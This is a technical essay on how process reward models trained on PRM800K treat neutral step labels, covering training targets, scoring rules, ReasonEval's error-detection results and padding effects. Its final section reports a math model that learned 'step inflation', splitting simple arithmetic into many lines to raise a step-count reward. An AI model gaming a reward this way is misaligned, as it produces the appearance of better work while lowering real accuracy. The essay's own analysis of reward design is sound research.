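$c_t$ can only be 1 or 0, so the researcher has to set it to 1 for neutral steps, set it to 0, or leave those steps out of the sum.

A researcher can leave neutral steps out of training in two ways. The first is to label them −100, since the example code in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* skips any position with that label. The steps then remain as context for later steps but give the PRM no training signal. The second is to delete them from the solution, which is riskier because a later step may rely on a formula that appeared only in a deleted line, and that step would then look unjustified even if it were sound.

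### Merging the labels after training

A three-way PRM lets the researcher postpone the decision. Suppose it is well calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often labellers choose each label. The probability that a two-way PRM should give then follows from simple arithmetic:

- Neutral-as-correct: $q_t = p_t^{+} + p_t^{0}$
- Neutral-as-error: $q_t = p_t^{+}$, because the chance of an "error" is $p_t^{0} + p_t^{-}$
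- Neutral-excluded: $q_t = p_t^{+} / (p_t^{+} + p_t^{-})$

Here is what that gives for three made-up steps:

| Step | Positive | Neutral | Negative | $q$, neutral-as-correct | $q$, neutral-as-error | $q$, neutral-excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful deduction | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Restatement | 0.06 | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.96 | 0.06 | 0.60 |
| False equation | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

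The calculation can't be reversed, because a two-label score doesn't distinguish neutral steps from the steps they were grouped with. A PRM trained with neutral-as-correct gives 0.96 to both the deduction and the restatement, while one trained with neutral-as-error gives 0.06 to both the restatement and the false equation. Changing how neutral steps are treated then requires going back to the original labels and retraining.

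The restatement's score of 0.60 under neutral-excluded is not very meaningful, because it depends only on the 10% of the probability that isn't neutral, and small changes move it a lot. If the positive probability fell from 0.06 to 0.03 and the neutral rose to 0.93, the score would drop to 0.43. A PRM trained without neutral steps still has to score them in use, and those scores could be almost anything.

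The three-way loss also contains the two-way one. For a step labelled positive,

$$-\log p_t^{+} = -\log\big(p_t^{+} + p_t^{0}\big) - \log\frac{p_t^{+}}{p_t^{+} + p_t^{0}}.$$

The first term after the equals sign is the neutral-as-correct loss. The second measures how well the PRM tells positive steps from neutral ones. The loss for neutral steps splits the same way, while the loss for negative steps is only the neutral-as-correct loss. So three-way training is neutral-as-correct training with an additional task.

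It isn't obvious whether the additional task helps. Learning to recognise progress might help the PRM represent the solution better. But OpenAI let labellers draw the line between Great and Okay in different places, so the PRM also has to fit a lot of noise. With unlimited data, the noise wouldn't matter and the sums above would be exact. A small PRM trained on few labels might do better if the researcher merged the three labels into two before training.

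Lightman and colleagues found that their large PRM was not perfectly calibrated and had a slight bias towards positive labels. If the extra positive probability is taken from the negative label, the calculated chance that a step is correct is too high under all three treatments.

### How an early neutral step can erase the rest

Many researchers train only on the steps up to and including the first error. *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025) describes the resulting targets for a solution as either all 1s or a run of 1s followed by a single 0. This is a problem when neutral steps count as errors, because the first neutral step then becomes the first error and all later steps are left out of training.

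In a hypothetical ten-step solution, step 2 only repeats a condition from the problem, step 10 contains an arithmetic mistake, and the other steps are useful.

| Treatment | Targets left for training | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Three labels kept | + 0 + + + + + + + − | 10 |
| Neutral-as-correct | 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 0 | 10 |
| Neutral-excluded, line kept as context | 1 _ 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 0 | 9 |
| Neutral-as-error | 1 0 | 2 |

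Treating neutral labels as errors discards eight labels here, including the one on the only false step, and leaves a true statement as the only example of an error.

Suppose each of the first nine steps has an independent 10% chance of being neutral and the real mistake is always at step 10. The mistake is kept only if none of the first nine steps is neutral, which has probability $0.9^9 \approx 0.39$. About 61% of the solutions would therefore lose their real mistake and keep a neutral step in its place. On average, 6.5 of the ten labels would be left.

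The loss is probably larger in practice, because solvers often restate the problem at the start. The solution about 20! and 200,000 is labeled 0, 0 and −1. If neutral counted as an error, only the first label would remain, and the PRM would be trained to score stating the goal of the problem as a mistake.

The usual reason for dropping the steps after a mistake is that it is unclear what "correct" means from that point on. This reason doesn't apply to the steps after a neutral one. A restatement changes no values, so the next step is as easy to judge as it would have been without it.

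A researcher can avoid losing steps by cutting the solution at its first negative label before turning the neutral labels into errors. The targets are then 1 0 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 0, and all ten steps remain. This is possible with PRM800K because its labellers continued past neutral steps.

The training method has to allow a correct step after an incorrect one, though, and some methods can't. In the standard set-up that Gadetsky and colleagues describe, the dataset stores one number for each solution, the position of its first error. For the ten-step solution that number could be 2 or 10, but neither shows that step 2 is neutral, steps 3 to 9 are correct and step 10 is incorrect.

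The order also matters for the sums in the previous section. A three-way PRM's positive probability matches the score from a neutral-as-error PRM trained on all ten targets. A PRM trained only on "1 0" was not trained on steps that follow a neutral step, so its scores for them may be quite different.

### OpenAI's 20% rule

Lightman and colleagues trained some reward models on three labels and others on two. In experiments with smaller models, they used their large three-way PRM in place of human labellers and converted its three probabilities into two labels.

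They counted a step as incorrect if the large PRM gave it a probability above 20% of being negative, and as correct otherwise. They call the threshold arbitrary, but they set it well below 50% to allow for the PRM's bias towards positive labels.

The rule treats neutral steps as correct, so a step passes if $p_t^{+} + p_t^{0}$ is at least 0.8. If the large PRM gives a step probabilities of 0.03 positive, 0.90 neutral and 0.07 negative, the step passes, even though the PRM rates it very unlikely to make progress. A step with probabilities of 0.75, 0.02 and 0.23 fails, although positive is by far its most likely label.

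If neutral steps counted as errors and the cut-off stayed the same, $p_t^{+}$ alone would have to reach 0.8, so a step confidently predicted to be neutral would fail. Lightman and colleagues also kept labels only up to the first incorrect step, to imitate their human data. If neutral steps counted as errors, the smaller PRMs would therefore have lost all labels after the first neutral step in each solution.

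They used the same rule to label whole solutions for training ORMs, counting a solution as correct only if every step passed. Because the rule applies to each step separately, it can accept solutions that are probably wrong. For example, a ten-step solution passes if the large PRM gives each step a 15% chance of being negative, but multiplying the chances that each step is acceptable gives only about a 20% chance that the whole solution is sound ($0.85^{10} \approx 0.20$).

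The smaller PRMs learned from positive and negative labels alone. The 2.6-fold gain from careful selection comes from these models, while the 78.2% best-of-N result comes from the large three-way PRM. The small base models also used roughly 200 times less compute in pretraining than the large one, so comparing the two kinds of PRM can't show whether three labels or two work better.

### What later users did with neutral labels

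Among later papers, *ProcessBench* explains most clearly how it reduced the three labels to two. For comparison with other PRMs, its researchers fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct on PRM800K, after removing training problems that also appear in the benchmark. They gave the PRM two outputs and, according to an appendix, treated the labels 1 and 0 as positive and −1 as negative.

Zhang and colleagues, from the same group, report results for a PRM trained on PRM800K's "hard labels". They define that term only for their automatic, value-based labels, so the definition doesn't cover a human rating of 0. Their PRM has the same F1 scores as the one in *ProcessBench* on all four parts of the benchmark (68.2, 62.6, 50.7 and 44.3). The two are almost certainly the same model, so neutral probably counted as correct there too.

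Other descriptions reduce PRM800K's three labels to two without mentioning the change. In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained PRMs from Llemma, an open language model for mathematics. They used PRM800K's labels on easier problems to see whether the PRMs could judge solutions to harder ones. They say that a PRM learns to predict "whether each step" is correct, which doesn't specify what it learned from a correct step labeled 0.

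*OpenR* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2024), an open-source toolkit for training reasoning models, introduced a PRM called Math-psa. Its training data combine PRM800K with two sets of automatic labels, Math-Shepherd and OpenR's own MATH-APS, and every step is marked + or −. Mixing the sources makes the treatment of neutral steps more important, because Math-Shepherd's value-based labels usually give a harmless restatement a +. If the PRM800K neutrals became −, Math-psa would have been trained on similar steps with opposite labels.

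In one of their examples, the problem is to find the sum of the roots of g(x) = f(x + 5), where f is a cubic polynomial. The solution opens with the statement that one first needs to understand how the roots of g relate to those of f, a step that a PRM800K labeller might well have rated 0. Math-psa gave this step 0.905, its highest score in the solution. It gave 0.593 to a later false claim that shifting a function sideways doesn't change the sum of its roots, and 0.182 to the wrong conclusion. Counting neutral steps as correct in training would produce a high opening score, but the automatic labels could have had the same effect, and one example is weak evidence.

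Khalifa and colleagues used the human labels in PRM800K to filter training examples for ThinkPRM, a PRM that writes out its reasoning about a solution and labels each step correct or incorrect. They used an open reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview, to check PRM800K solutions in the same way, and kept 1,000 checks in which every verdict matched the human label. These checks covered about 8,000 steps.

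Matching a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect" to a "neutral" label requires a further rule. If neutral counts as correct, a check passes when it accepts a restatement. If neutral matches neither verdict, the filter removes every solution with a neutral step. With eight steps per solution and a 10% chance that each is neutral, that would be 57% of solutions. If neutral counts as an error, the filter may remove nearly as many, because a model looking for mistakes will rarely reject a true restatement.

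ThinkPRM may therefore depend less on the choice than a PRM trained directly on the labels. Khalifa and colleagues also trained such a PRM, DiscPRM, as a baseline. They used 712,000 labels and the two-way loss, so any step labeled neutral must have had a target of 1 or 0.

*SPARE*, by Rizvi, Zhu and Gurevych, presents a method for labelling steps automatically by comparing them with a reference solution. It describes a similar filter in another PRM, R-PRM, which also keeps written checks whose step labels agree with PRM800K's. The description doesn't cover neutral steps.

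Training software can also force the decision. *PRM Trainer*, part of Hugging Face's TRL library, takes a list of true-or-false values or numbers that indicate whether each step is correct. Its documentation demonstrates the tool with two classes and Math-Shepherd's labels, and doesn't mention PRM800K. Anyone who converts PRM800K for the tool has to decide what a 0 becomes, and the conversion code is the best place to check which choice they made.

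That line is easy to get wrong because 0 has several meanings. It means neutral in PRM800K but incorrect as a two-way target. In the three-label code from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, it means negative, because the code renumbers −1, 0 and 1 as 0, 1 and 2. Python's standard conversion to true or false turns 0 into false and every other number into true, so a script that applied it to the original PRM800K labels would mark neutral steps as incorrect and negative steps as correct.

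The table shows how neutral steps were handled, according to each source. "Not stated" means that the source's description of its training data doesn't include this information, though supplementary material or code may.

| Model or tool | What the PRM learns to predict | Neutral steps |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's large PRM | Three labels | Kept as a separate label |
| OpenAI's smaller PRMs | Two labels from the large PRM | Correct, unless the negative probability is above 20% |
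| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K, in *ProcessBench* | Two labels | Correct |
| PRM800K baseline of Zhang and colleagues | Two labels | Not stated, but probably correct |
| Llemma PRMs of Sun and colleagues | Whether each step is correct | Not stated |
| Math-psa, in *OpenR* | + or − | Not stated |
| ThinkPRM, by Khalifa and colleagues | Written verdicts that match PRM800K | Not stated |
| DiscPRM, by Khalifa and colleagues | Two labels | Not stated |
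| R-PRM, as Rizvi and colleagues describe it | Written verdicts that match PRM800K | Not stated |
| Hugging Face's PRM Trainer | True or false, or a number | Not stated |

Only one later model has a stated treatment of neutral steps, and it counts them as correct. Later works that don't state their treatment may not all have done the same.

### Why PRMs trained on PRM800K may not be comparable

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that trains the same model on PRM800K under two treatments of the neutral label. Lightman and colleagues compared treatments only when scoring solutions with a PRM they had already trained. In the closest experiment, Yu and colleagues got better results on GSM8K when they treated unhelpful steps as errors. Their labels came from GPT-4, so the result may not carry over to human labels on harder problems.

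Without such an experiment, it's hard to know how much of the difference between two PRMs comes from their neutral labels. Khalifa and colleagues report that ThinkPRM beats PRMs trained on about a hundred times as many labels by up to 8 points on *ProcessBench*. They plausibly credit its written reasoning, but *ProcessBench* doesn't count a harmless restatement as an error. If DiscPRM was trained to treat neutral steps as errors, it would tend to flag such restatements and lose points, and part of the gap would come from how its training used neutral labels.

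Lightman and colleagues' training set has about 10.7 labels per solution. Khalifa and colleagues describe DiscPRM's data as the entire dataset, but count 712,000 labels from 98,000 solutions, or 7.3 per solution. The number of labels per solution would fall if they dropped neutral steps, cut solutions at the first neutral step, or left out the alternative steps that labellers also rated, so we can't tell from the totals how they treated neutral steps.

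Zhang and colleagues count 264,000 samples after removing overlap with their test problems, and Rizvi and colleagues list 250,000 for what seems to be the same model. Both figures are more than twice the number of solutions in the raw release, so the samples can't each be a separate solution. Perhaps each alternative step, together with the lines before it, became its own sample. In that case the opening lines of a solution would appear in the training data several times, and the treatment of neutral openings would have a larger effect.

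The PRMs also start from different base models, and some are trained on other datasets or on only part of PRM800K. A results table could list two PRMs that differ in all these ways as "trained on PRM800K".

A PRM's behaviour can give some indication of how its training treated neutral steps. The PRM800K model in *ProcessBench* accepts 90.1% of the error-free solutions to MATH problems, and these solutions average six steps. If 10% of the steps were neutral, independently of one another, about 47% of the solutions would contain at least one, and a PRM that rejected every neutral step could accept no more than about 53%. The 90.1% rate fits the neutral-as-correct treatment that the appendix describes. The difference between the two treatments may be smaller in practice, because *ProcessBench* used a language model to regroup the lines into fuller steps, which probably left fewer steps that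 only restate something.

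## Scoring solutions with neutral steps as correct or as errors

A PRM that predicts three labels gives each step a positive, a neutral and a negative probability. To pick the best of several solutions, a researcher has to combine these probabilities into one score per solution, which means deciding whether to count neutral steps as correct or as errors. In OpenAI's test, this choice changed the share of right answers by less than one percentage point. When Xia and colleagues used a similar PRM to find wrong steps, the same choice changed the result by almost 13 points for one of their models.

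### From three probabilities to one score

With $p_t^{+}$, $p_t^{0}$ and $p_t^{-}$ again standing for the PRM's three label probabilities, the step score $r_t$ is either

$$r_t = p_t^{+} + p_t^{0} \quad \text{(neutral-as-correct)}$$

or

$$r_t = p_t^{+} \quad \text{(neutral-as-error)}.$$

The solution score combines the scores of all $T$ steps, usually by taking their product or their minimum:

$$S_{\text{prod}} = \prod_{t=1}^{T} r_t \qquad \text{or} \qquad S_{\min} = \min_{t}\, r_t .$$

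Lightman and colleagues describe the product of the step probabilities as the probability that every step is correct, which fits well when neutral steps count as correct. Their labellers continued past neutral steps and stopped at negative ones, so the PRM was trained to judge each step only when all the earlier ones were acceptable. Multiplying these probabilities gives the chance that the whole solution is acceptable. If neutral steps count as errors, the product is closer to the chance that every step makes progress, and many sound solutions contain a step that doesn't.

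The product also falls with every extra step, even a good one. Five steps that each score 0.96 have a product of 0.82, and twenty have a product of 0.44, while the minimum is 0.96 in both cases. Lightman and colleagues describe this as a slight bias against longer solutions.

Under the product, the split used earlier for the training loss also relates the two scores:

$$\prod_t p_t^{+} = \prod_t \big(p_t^{+} + p_t^{0}\big) \times \prod_t \frac{p_t^{+}}{p_t^{+} + p_t^{0}} .$$

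The left side is the neutral-as-error score, and the first product on the right is the neutral-as-correct score. The last product estimates the chance that every step makes progress, given that none is wrong. The neutral-as-error score therefore still reflects mistakes, but it is also lower for any solution that seems to waste steps.

### A ranking that reverses

Suppose a PRM is used to choose between two solutions. Solution A opens with a remark about the goal of the problem and then solves it in three steps. Solution B also takes three steps but has no opening remark, and the PRM gives its steps lower probabilities of being correct than the three solving steps in A.

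| Step | Positive | Neutral | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, opening remark | 0.20 | 0.78 | 0.02 |
| A, each of three further steps | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| B, each of three steps | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.15 |

With neutral-as-correct, A's product is 0.98 × 0.96³ ≈ 0.87 and B's is 0.85³ ≈ 0.61. With neutral-as-error, A's product is 0.20 × 0.90³ ≈ 0.15 and B's is 0.80³ ≈ 0.51. The minimum reverses the ranking too:

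| Scoring rule | A | B | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral-as-correct, product | 0.87 | 0.61 | A |
| Neutral-as-correct, minimum | 0.96 | 0.85 | A |
| Neutral-as-error, product | 0.15 | 0.51 | B |
| Neutral-as-error, minimum | 0.20 | 0.80 | B |

The PRM estimates a 13% chance that A contains a negative step and a 39% chance that B does. B still scores higher when neutral steps count as errors, because A's opening remark lowers the product about as much as fifteen extra steps at 0.90 each would. The opening remark would need a positive probability of just over 0.70 for A to score higher under that rule.

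Averaging the step scores reduces the penalty but doesn't remove it. A averages 0.97 to B's 0.85 when neutral steps count as correct, but 0.73 to B's 0.80 when they count as errors, so the ranking still reverses. If the researcher instead drops the neutral probability, rescales the other two and multiplies the step scores, A wins by 0.80 to 0.60. A also wins under both treatments if only the last step counts, since neither solution ends with a neutral step.

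### OpenAI's test of the four combinations

Lightman and colleagues tried all four combinations with their large PRM. For each combination, the table gives the share and number of the 500 test problems with a right answer under best-of-1,860 selection.

| | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral-as-correct | 78.2% (391) | 77.6% (388) |
| Neutral-as-error | 77.4% (387) | 77.8% (389) |

"Let's Verify Step by Step" describes the differences as minor and, for the rest of the paper, scores each solution by the product of its step scores, counting neutral steps as correct. Counting them as errors led to four fewer solved problems under the product but one more under the minimum.

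Four problems out of 500 is too small a gap to show that one rule is better. Only problems where one rule picks a right answer and the other a wrong one help to compare them. In the most favourable case, there were exactly four of these and neutral-as-correct won them all. If the rules were equally good, a split that lopsided would still happen 12.5% of the time, the same chance as four coin tosses all landing the same way. Any other split with a gap of four is weaker evidence. If neutral-as-correct won 12 problems and lost 8, for example, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about half the time. Even with no losses, it would need six wins to get below the usual 5% threshold.

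The test doesn't show that the rules are equally good either. If neutral-as-correct won on 12 problems and lost on 8, a rough 95% interval for the difference would run from 1 point in favour of neutral-as-error to 2.6 points in favour of neutral-as-correct. Lightman and colleagues don't report how many problems changed in each direction, so we can't calculate the actual interval. The result also comes from one trained PRM judging one generator's solutions to one set of problems.

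They also compared the rules on the same 500 problems they used for their main result. Picking the best of four close results tends to overstate performance, so 78.2% may be slightly high. The lowest of the four is only 0.8 points below it, however, so this can't have made much difference.

### Later comparisons

Nobody appears to have repeated this comparison in 2025 or 2026. Later studies have mostly either left out the neutral steps or tried different ways of combining step scores from PRMs that don't give neutral steps a separate probability.

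*The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) compares the product, minimum, maximum and mean of the step scores in best-of-N and reports that the choice matters considerably. The maximum did badly, as one would expect from a rule that lets a single good step hide an error elsewhere. The mean did slightly better than the minimum, but the researchers kept the minimum as their default because one error is enough to invalidate a proof.

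That reason supports using the minimum step score only if neutral steps count as correct. A restatement doesn't invalidate a proof, but if neutral steps count as errors, it would usually have the lowest score in an otherwise sound solution. The minimum would then rank such solutions by how little their least informative step adds.

In work on models that use tools, Fan and colleagues chose among eight attempts at each task by counting the steps that a language model had labelled positive. Neutral and negative steps both added nothing to the score. The researchers also tried choosing by the share of steps labelled positive, so each neutral step lowered the score. Choosing by share did better than choosing by count with all five models they tested, by 3.8 to 7.6 percentage points.

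This could mean that penalising empty steps is useful, but a count also favours long attempts, which would explain the same result. The percentages look like fractions of 53 tasks, so a gap of 3.8 points would be only two tasks. Fan and colleagues don't report a version that credits neutral steps, so we can't tell from their results whether withholding credit was right.

Tests of error detection have continued to leave out neutral steps instead of scoring them as correct or as errors. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) introduces a PRM that scores 62.23 on VisualProcessBench with neutral steps excluded, 1.40 points above the next-best method in the paper's comparison.

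### ReasonEval's test of the neutral probability

The clearest evidence that the choice can matter comes from ReasonEval, a grader that Xia and colleagues trained on PRM800K to score validity and redundancy separately. They replaced the part of an existing language model that predicts the next word with one that gives probabilities for positive, neutral and negative. They then trained the model for one pass through the data, using only its prediction at the end of each step.

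A step's validity score is the probability that it is positive plus the probability that it is neutral, so this score counts neutral steps as correct. Its redundancy score is the neutral probability alone. For a whole solution, validity is the lowest validity score of any step, and redundancy is the highest redundancy score.

Xia and colleagues built seven versions of ReasonEval from different base models. Six had about 7 billion parameters and the seventh, based on Llemma, had 34 billion. To test how well the models found mistakes, the researchers made a dataset called MR-MATH. Undergraduates with a strong background in mathematics checked solutions by Abel and WizardMath and marked the first wrong step, if there was one. The dataset has 159 solutions, 83 with a wrong step and 76 without. All of them reach the right answer, so a grader can't do well just by recognising wrong answers.

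The main measure was the area under the curve (AUC). For single steps, this is the chance that a randomly chosen correct step scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 50 is no better than guessing, and 100 means every correct step outscores every wrong one. AUC doesn't require a cut-off between "correct" and "wrong", so it can compare two kinds of score even if one is usually lower than the other.

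To see how the neutral probability affects the AUC, take the useful deduction and the restatement from the earlier example of merged labels, and add a wrong calculation:

| Step | Positive | Neutral | Negative | Neutral-as-correct | Neutral-as-error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful deduction | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Restatement | 0.06 | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.96 | 0.06 |
| Wrong calculation | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

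If neutral steps count as correct, both correct steps score higher than the wrong one and the AUC is 100. The AUC drops to 50 if neutral steps count as errors, because the restatement then scores below the wrong calculation, even though the PRM assigns the restatement almost no probability of containing a mistake.

Xia and colleagues repeated the MR-MATH test with the neutral probability left out of the validity score. These are the step-level results for the weakest and strongest versions of ReasonEval on that test:

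| Base model | AUC with neutral probability | AUC without it | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 80.0 | 67.1 | 12.9 |
| Llemma-34B | 92.8 | 89.6 | 3.2 |

When the score leaves out the neutral probability, the chance that the Llama2-7B version of ReasonEval scores a wrong step above a correct one rises from 20% to about 33%. This 12.9-point fall in AUC is as large as the gap between the Llama2-7B and Llemma-34B versions when the score includes the neutral probability. A PRM based on Mistral-7B and trained on Math-Shepherd's two-way automatic labels had an AUC of 77.2 on the same steps. The Llama2-7B version does better than that PRM with the neutral probability and much worse without it.

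A few odd steps couldn't have caused the larger fall. The AUC is the share of wrong steps that a correct step outscores, averaged over all the correct steps. That share can't fall by more than 100 points for any one step, so an average fall of 12.9 points means that it fell for at least 12.9% of the correct steps. For Llemma-34B, the minimum is about 3%.

The fall of 3.2 points is less certain than the fall of 12.9. With 83 wrong steps, an AUC near 93 has a standard error of about two points if the steps are independent. Comparing two scores for the same steps is more precise, but the smaller fall could still be partly chance. An AUC of 80 has a standard error of about three points, so chance is unlikely to explain the larger fall.

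Llama2-7B may have lost so much more because a weaker model has more trouble telling useful steps from redundant ones. OpenAI let its labellers make this distinction differently, and Abel and WizardMath write in a different style from the solutions in PRM800K, which would make the distinction even harder to learn. If the PRM splits its probability almost evenly between positive and neutral, the sum is still high and the step counts as valid. The positive probability alone can be quite low, so a step can score poorly because the PRM is uncertain whether it makes progress, even when the PRM gives little probability to an error. This explanation is an inference, as the published AUCs don't show which steps changed rank.

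Two appendix tables in the January 2025 version of the paper repeat the same figures for what are supposed to be different measurements. One table compares validity scores with and without the neutral probability, and the other compares ways of combining step scores. A column of step-level results from the first table reappears in the second as the result of taking the minimum over a solution, and a column of solution-level results reappears as the result of taking the arithmetic mean. The columns match for all seven base models, which could hardly be a coincidence.

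The step-level AUCs of 80.0 and 92.8 are probably sound, because they also appear in the paper's main results. The figures without the neutral probability can't be cross-checked this way. Xia and colleagues published the paper in the AAAI conference proceedings in April 2025, and anyone using the solution-level comparison should first check it against that version.

### Whole solutions with a hidden mistake

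The choice can also affect estimates of how often models reach the right answer through wrong working. Xia and colleagues estimated this with ReasonEval, counting a solution with a right answer as flawed if its validity score was below 0.25. By this measure, 29.8% of the right answers from Abel's 13-billion-parameter version and 31.3% of those from WizardMath's involved a wrong step. People who checked one solution per problem found 29.2% and 28.3%, respectively.

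The researchers used the human checks to help set the cut-off, which makes the close match less impressive. The same cut-off would clearly not work if neutral steps counted as errors. In the earlier example, solution A's opening remark has a positive probability of 0.20, so A would count as flawed even though the PRM gives every step at least a 96% chance of being acceptable. Abel often starts by restating the problem, so its estimated rate of flawed solutions would probably rise a lot.

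A lower cut-off would accept some of these openings, but it would also accept wrong steps to which the PRM gave only a moderately low positive probability. In the table of three steps above, no cut-off on the positive probability can both accept the restatement at 0.06 and reject the wrong calculation at 0.30.

### Why the choice barely changes final answers

Part of the explanation is that switching scoring rules can change which solution the PRM picks without changing the answer. Zheng (2026), in *StrictPRMBench*, measured how often this happens with a different pair of rules, the product of the step scores and their geometric mean. For a solution with $T$ steps, the geometric mean is the $T$-th root of the product, which removes the penalty for length. A PRM from Alibaba's Qwen team scored 32 solutions to each problem, and both rules used the same step scores.

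| | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | 500 | 500 |
| Rules chose different solutions | 121 | 216 |
| Both choices right | 107 | 149 |
| Only the product's choice right | 3 | 8 |
| Only the geometric mean's choice right | 3 | 5 |
| Both choices wrong | 8 | 54 |

The two rules gave different results on 337 of the 1,000 problems, but only 19 of these differences affected whether the answer was right, and most of those cancelled out. Both rules got 447 problems right on GSM8K. On MATH, the product got 372 right and the other rule got 369. Zheng points out that this doesn't prove the rules are equivalent, since the 95% interval for the MATH difference runs from −0.8 to +2.0 percentage points.

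Something similar probably happened in OpenAI's test, though this is an inference because Lightman and colleagues report only the final accuracy. The PRM could have chosen different solutions under the two treatments for hundreds of the 500 problems and still produced the four-problem gap. With up to 1,860 solutions to choose from, it can often find another one with the same answer and less filler.

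Candidates for the same problem also tend to be written in similar ways, since they come from the same generator. If solution B opened with the same remark as solution A, its neutral-as-error product would fall from 0.51 to 0.10, and A would rank first again with 0.15. In the formula that relates the two treatments, the factor for neutral steps would then be similar for every candidate and would mostly cancel. The ranking changes only when some candidates have noticeably more neutral steps than others.

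Even when the selected solution does change, accuracy could rise or fall. Xia and colleagues found higher redundancy scores in solutions with wrong answers, so penalising neutral steps might sometimes keep the PRM from selecting a wrong answer. At other times it would make the PRM reject a careful solution in favour of a terse one with a mistake. These gains and losses could partly cancel out, which would fit the small and inconsistent differences in OpenAI's table.

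Best-of-N is also not very sensitive to differences between graders in general. The PRMs that Zhang and colleagues trained on four sets of step labels differed by at most 1.6 points in best-of-8, but by up to 27.6 points in F1 on *ProcessBench*, which measures how well they find errors. Best-of-N is therefore unlikely to show the effect of treating neutral steps differently.

Zhang and colleagues suggest another reason for this. Under both the product and the minimum, the lowest step score largely determines which solution is chosen. In several published PRMs, the final step had the lowest score in more than 40% of solutions. The final step usually contains the answer and is seldom neutral, so with these PRMs the treatment of neutral steps would often make no difference. However, they weren't trained to predict three labels. If a PRM is trained on all three and neutral steps are scored as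 errors, a filler line could easily get the lowest score instead.

The task of finding wrong steps doesn't have the same protection. The AUC compares steps from different solutions and problems, so a restatement in one solution is ranked against a false equation in another. A habit that solutions share, such as opening with a line that adds nothing, doesn't cancel out, because each of those lines has to outscore the wrong steps by itself. A right answer also can't make up for a misjudged step.

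The ReasonEval result also depends partly on how MR-MATH is labeled. The undergraduates marked steps that were wrong, and a harmless restatement isn't wrong, so a score that penalizes restatements along with mistakes is bound to do somewhat worse. If they had marked every step that made no progress, leaving out the neutral probability would probably have helped. The experiment therefore can't settle whether steps that make no progress deserve a penalty, but it does show how much the penalty can worsen results when the aim is to find mistakes.

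Step-by-step search may fall between these two uses. A PRM that guides a search compares possible next steps before the solutions are finished, so it can end up comparing an empty step directly with a useful one. In Yu and colleagues' GSM8K results, treating unnecessary steps as errors during training helped more in search than in choosing among finished solutions. This fits the pattern, though the results come from a change in training rather than scoring and may partly reflect chance.

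The contrast between best-of-N and error detection comes from two different experiments. OpenAI's PRM was built on GPT-4 and scored GPT-4's solutions, while ReasonEval used much smaller models and scored solutions in an unfamiliar style. A cleaner test would use one three-way PRM to score the same solutions twice, counting neutral steps as correct and then as errors, and measure how well each scoring selects correct final answers and detects wrong steps. Xia and colleagues released their best ReasonEval model, so this wouldn't require training a new one.

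## Reward models and correct steps that add nothing

A reward model that counts every neutral step as correct gives the same credit to a line that repeats the problem as to a line that solves it. OpenAI had a similar problem in phase 1 of collecting the labels, when solutions kept getting stuck in runs of neutral steps. Lightman and colleagues explain that each solution in that phase continued from a random positive candidate step, or from a neutral one if there were no positives.

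That rule already ranked neutral steps below positive ones, but it didn't prevent stalling. Whenever all the acceptable candidates were neutral, the solution continued with one of them, and there was no limit on how often this could happen. Chance alone would rarely produce a long run of neutral steps. If each set of candidates had a 70% chance of including a positive step, the next five steps would all be neutral only 0.2% of the time. But if stalling makes more stalling likely, and that chance drops to 20%, it would happen 33% of the time. This is plausible, because language models tend to continue in the style of the preceding text.

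Phase 2 used pre-written solutions, which avoided the problem during data collection but did not settle how a reward model should score a correct step that adds nothing.

### How padding changes a score

Suppose a solution has four useful steps and one false one, and the solver adds five true restatements. The earlier example of a three-way PRM gave a useful step and a restatement 0.96 each when neutral counted as correct, and a false equation 0.10. When neutral counted as an error, the three scores were 0.90, 0.06 and 0.06. The solution scores are then:

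| Solution score | Neutral-as-correct, 5 steps | With 5 restatements | Neutral-as-error, 5 steps | With 5 restatements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 3.94 | 8.74 | 3.66 | 3.96 |
| Mean | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.40 |
| Product | 0.085 | 0.069 | 0.039 | 0.00000003 |
| Minimum | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

When neutral steps count as correct, padding more than doubles the sum. It also raises the mean, because the false step is now one of ten instead of one of five. The product falls by 18% because it is slightly biased against longer solutions. This bias doesn't distinguish padding from useful work, since adding five useful steps instead would have lowered the product by the same amount.

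Counting neutral steps as errors reverses the effect of restatements on the mean, but the penalty is much too large when the step scores are multiplied, because each restatement cuts the solution's score by 94%. A gentler option is to add up the labels as PRM800K stores them (+1, 0 and −1), which gives a total of 3 with or without the restatements.

How a PRM scores correct steps that add nothing matters a great deal when the scores are used as a reward to train the generator, but not much when the PRM only chooses among finished solutions, because then the generator isn't learning from the scores.

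### What happens in training

In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter math model with rewards from a PRM. The PRM generated a short check of each step, marked the step correct or incorrect, and then gave a yes-or-no verdict on the whole solution. The math model generated 16 solutions to each problem, and training made it more likely to generate the ones that scored above the group's average.

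One of the four rewards they tried was

$$r = 0.4 \cdot \frac{k}{n} + 0.6\, y,$$

where the PRM marks $k$ of the $n$ steps correct, and $y$ is 1 if its verdict is yes and 0 if it is no. With only two labels, a step that does nothing useful still counts towards $k$ as long as it is true.

The math model learned to break simple operations into many small steps, which the researchers call step inflation. Its solution to one problem grew from 19 steps after 80 rounds of training to 39 after 270, with basic addition spread over several lines. Across all problems, the reward and the average number of steps rose together. This reward led to the lowest test accuracy of the four.

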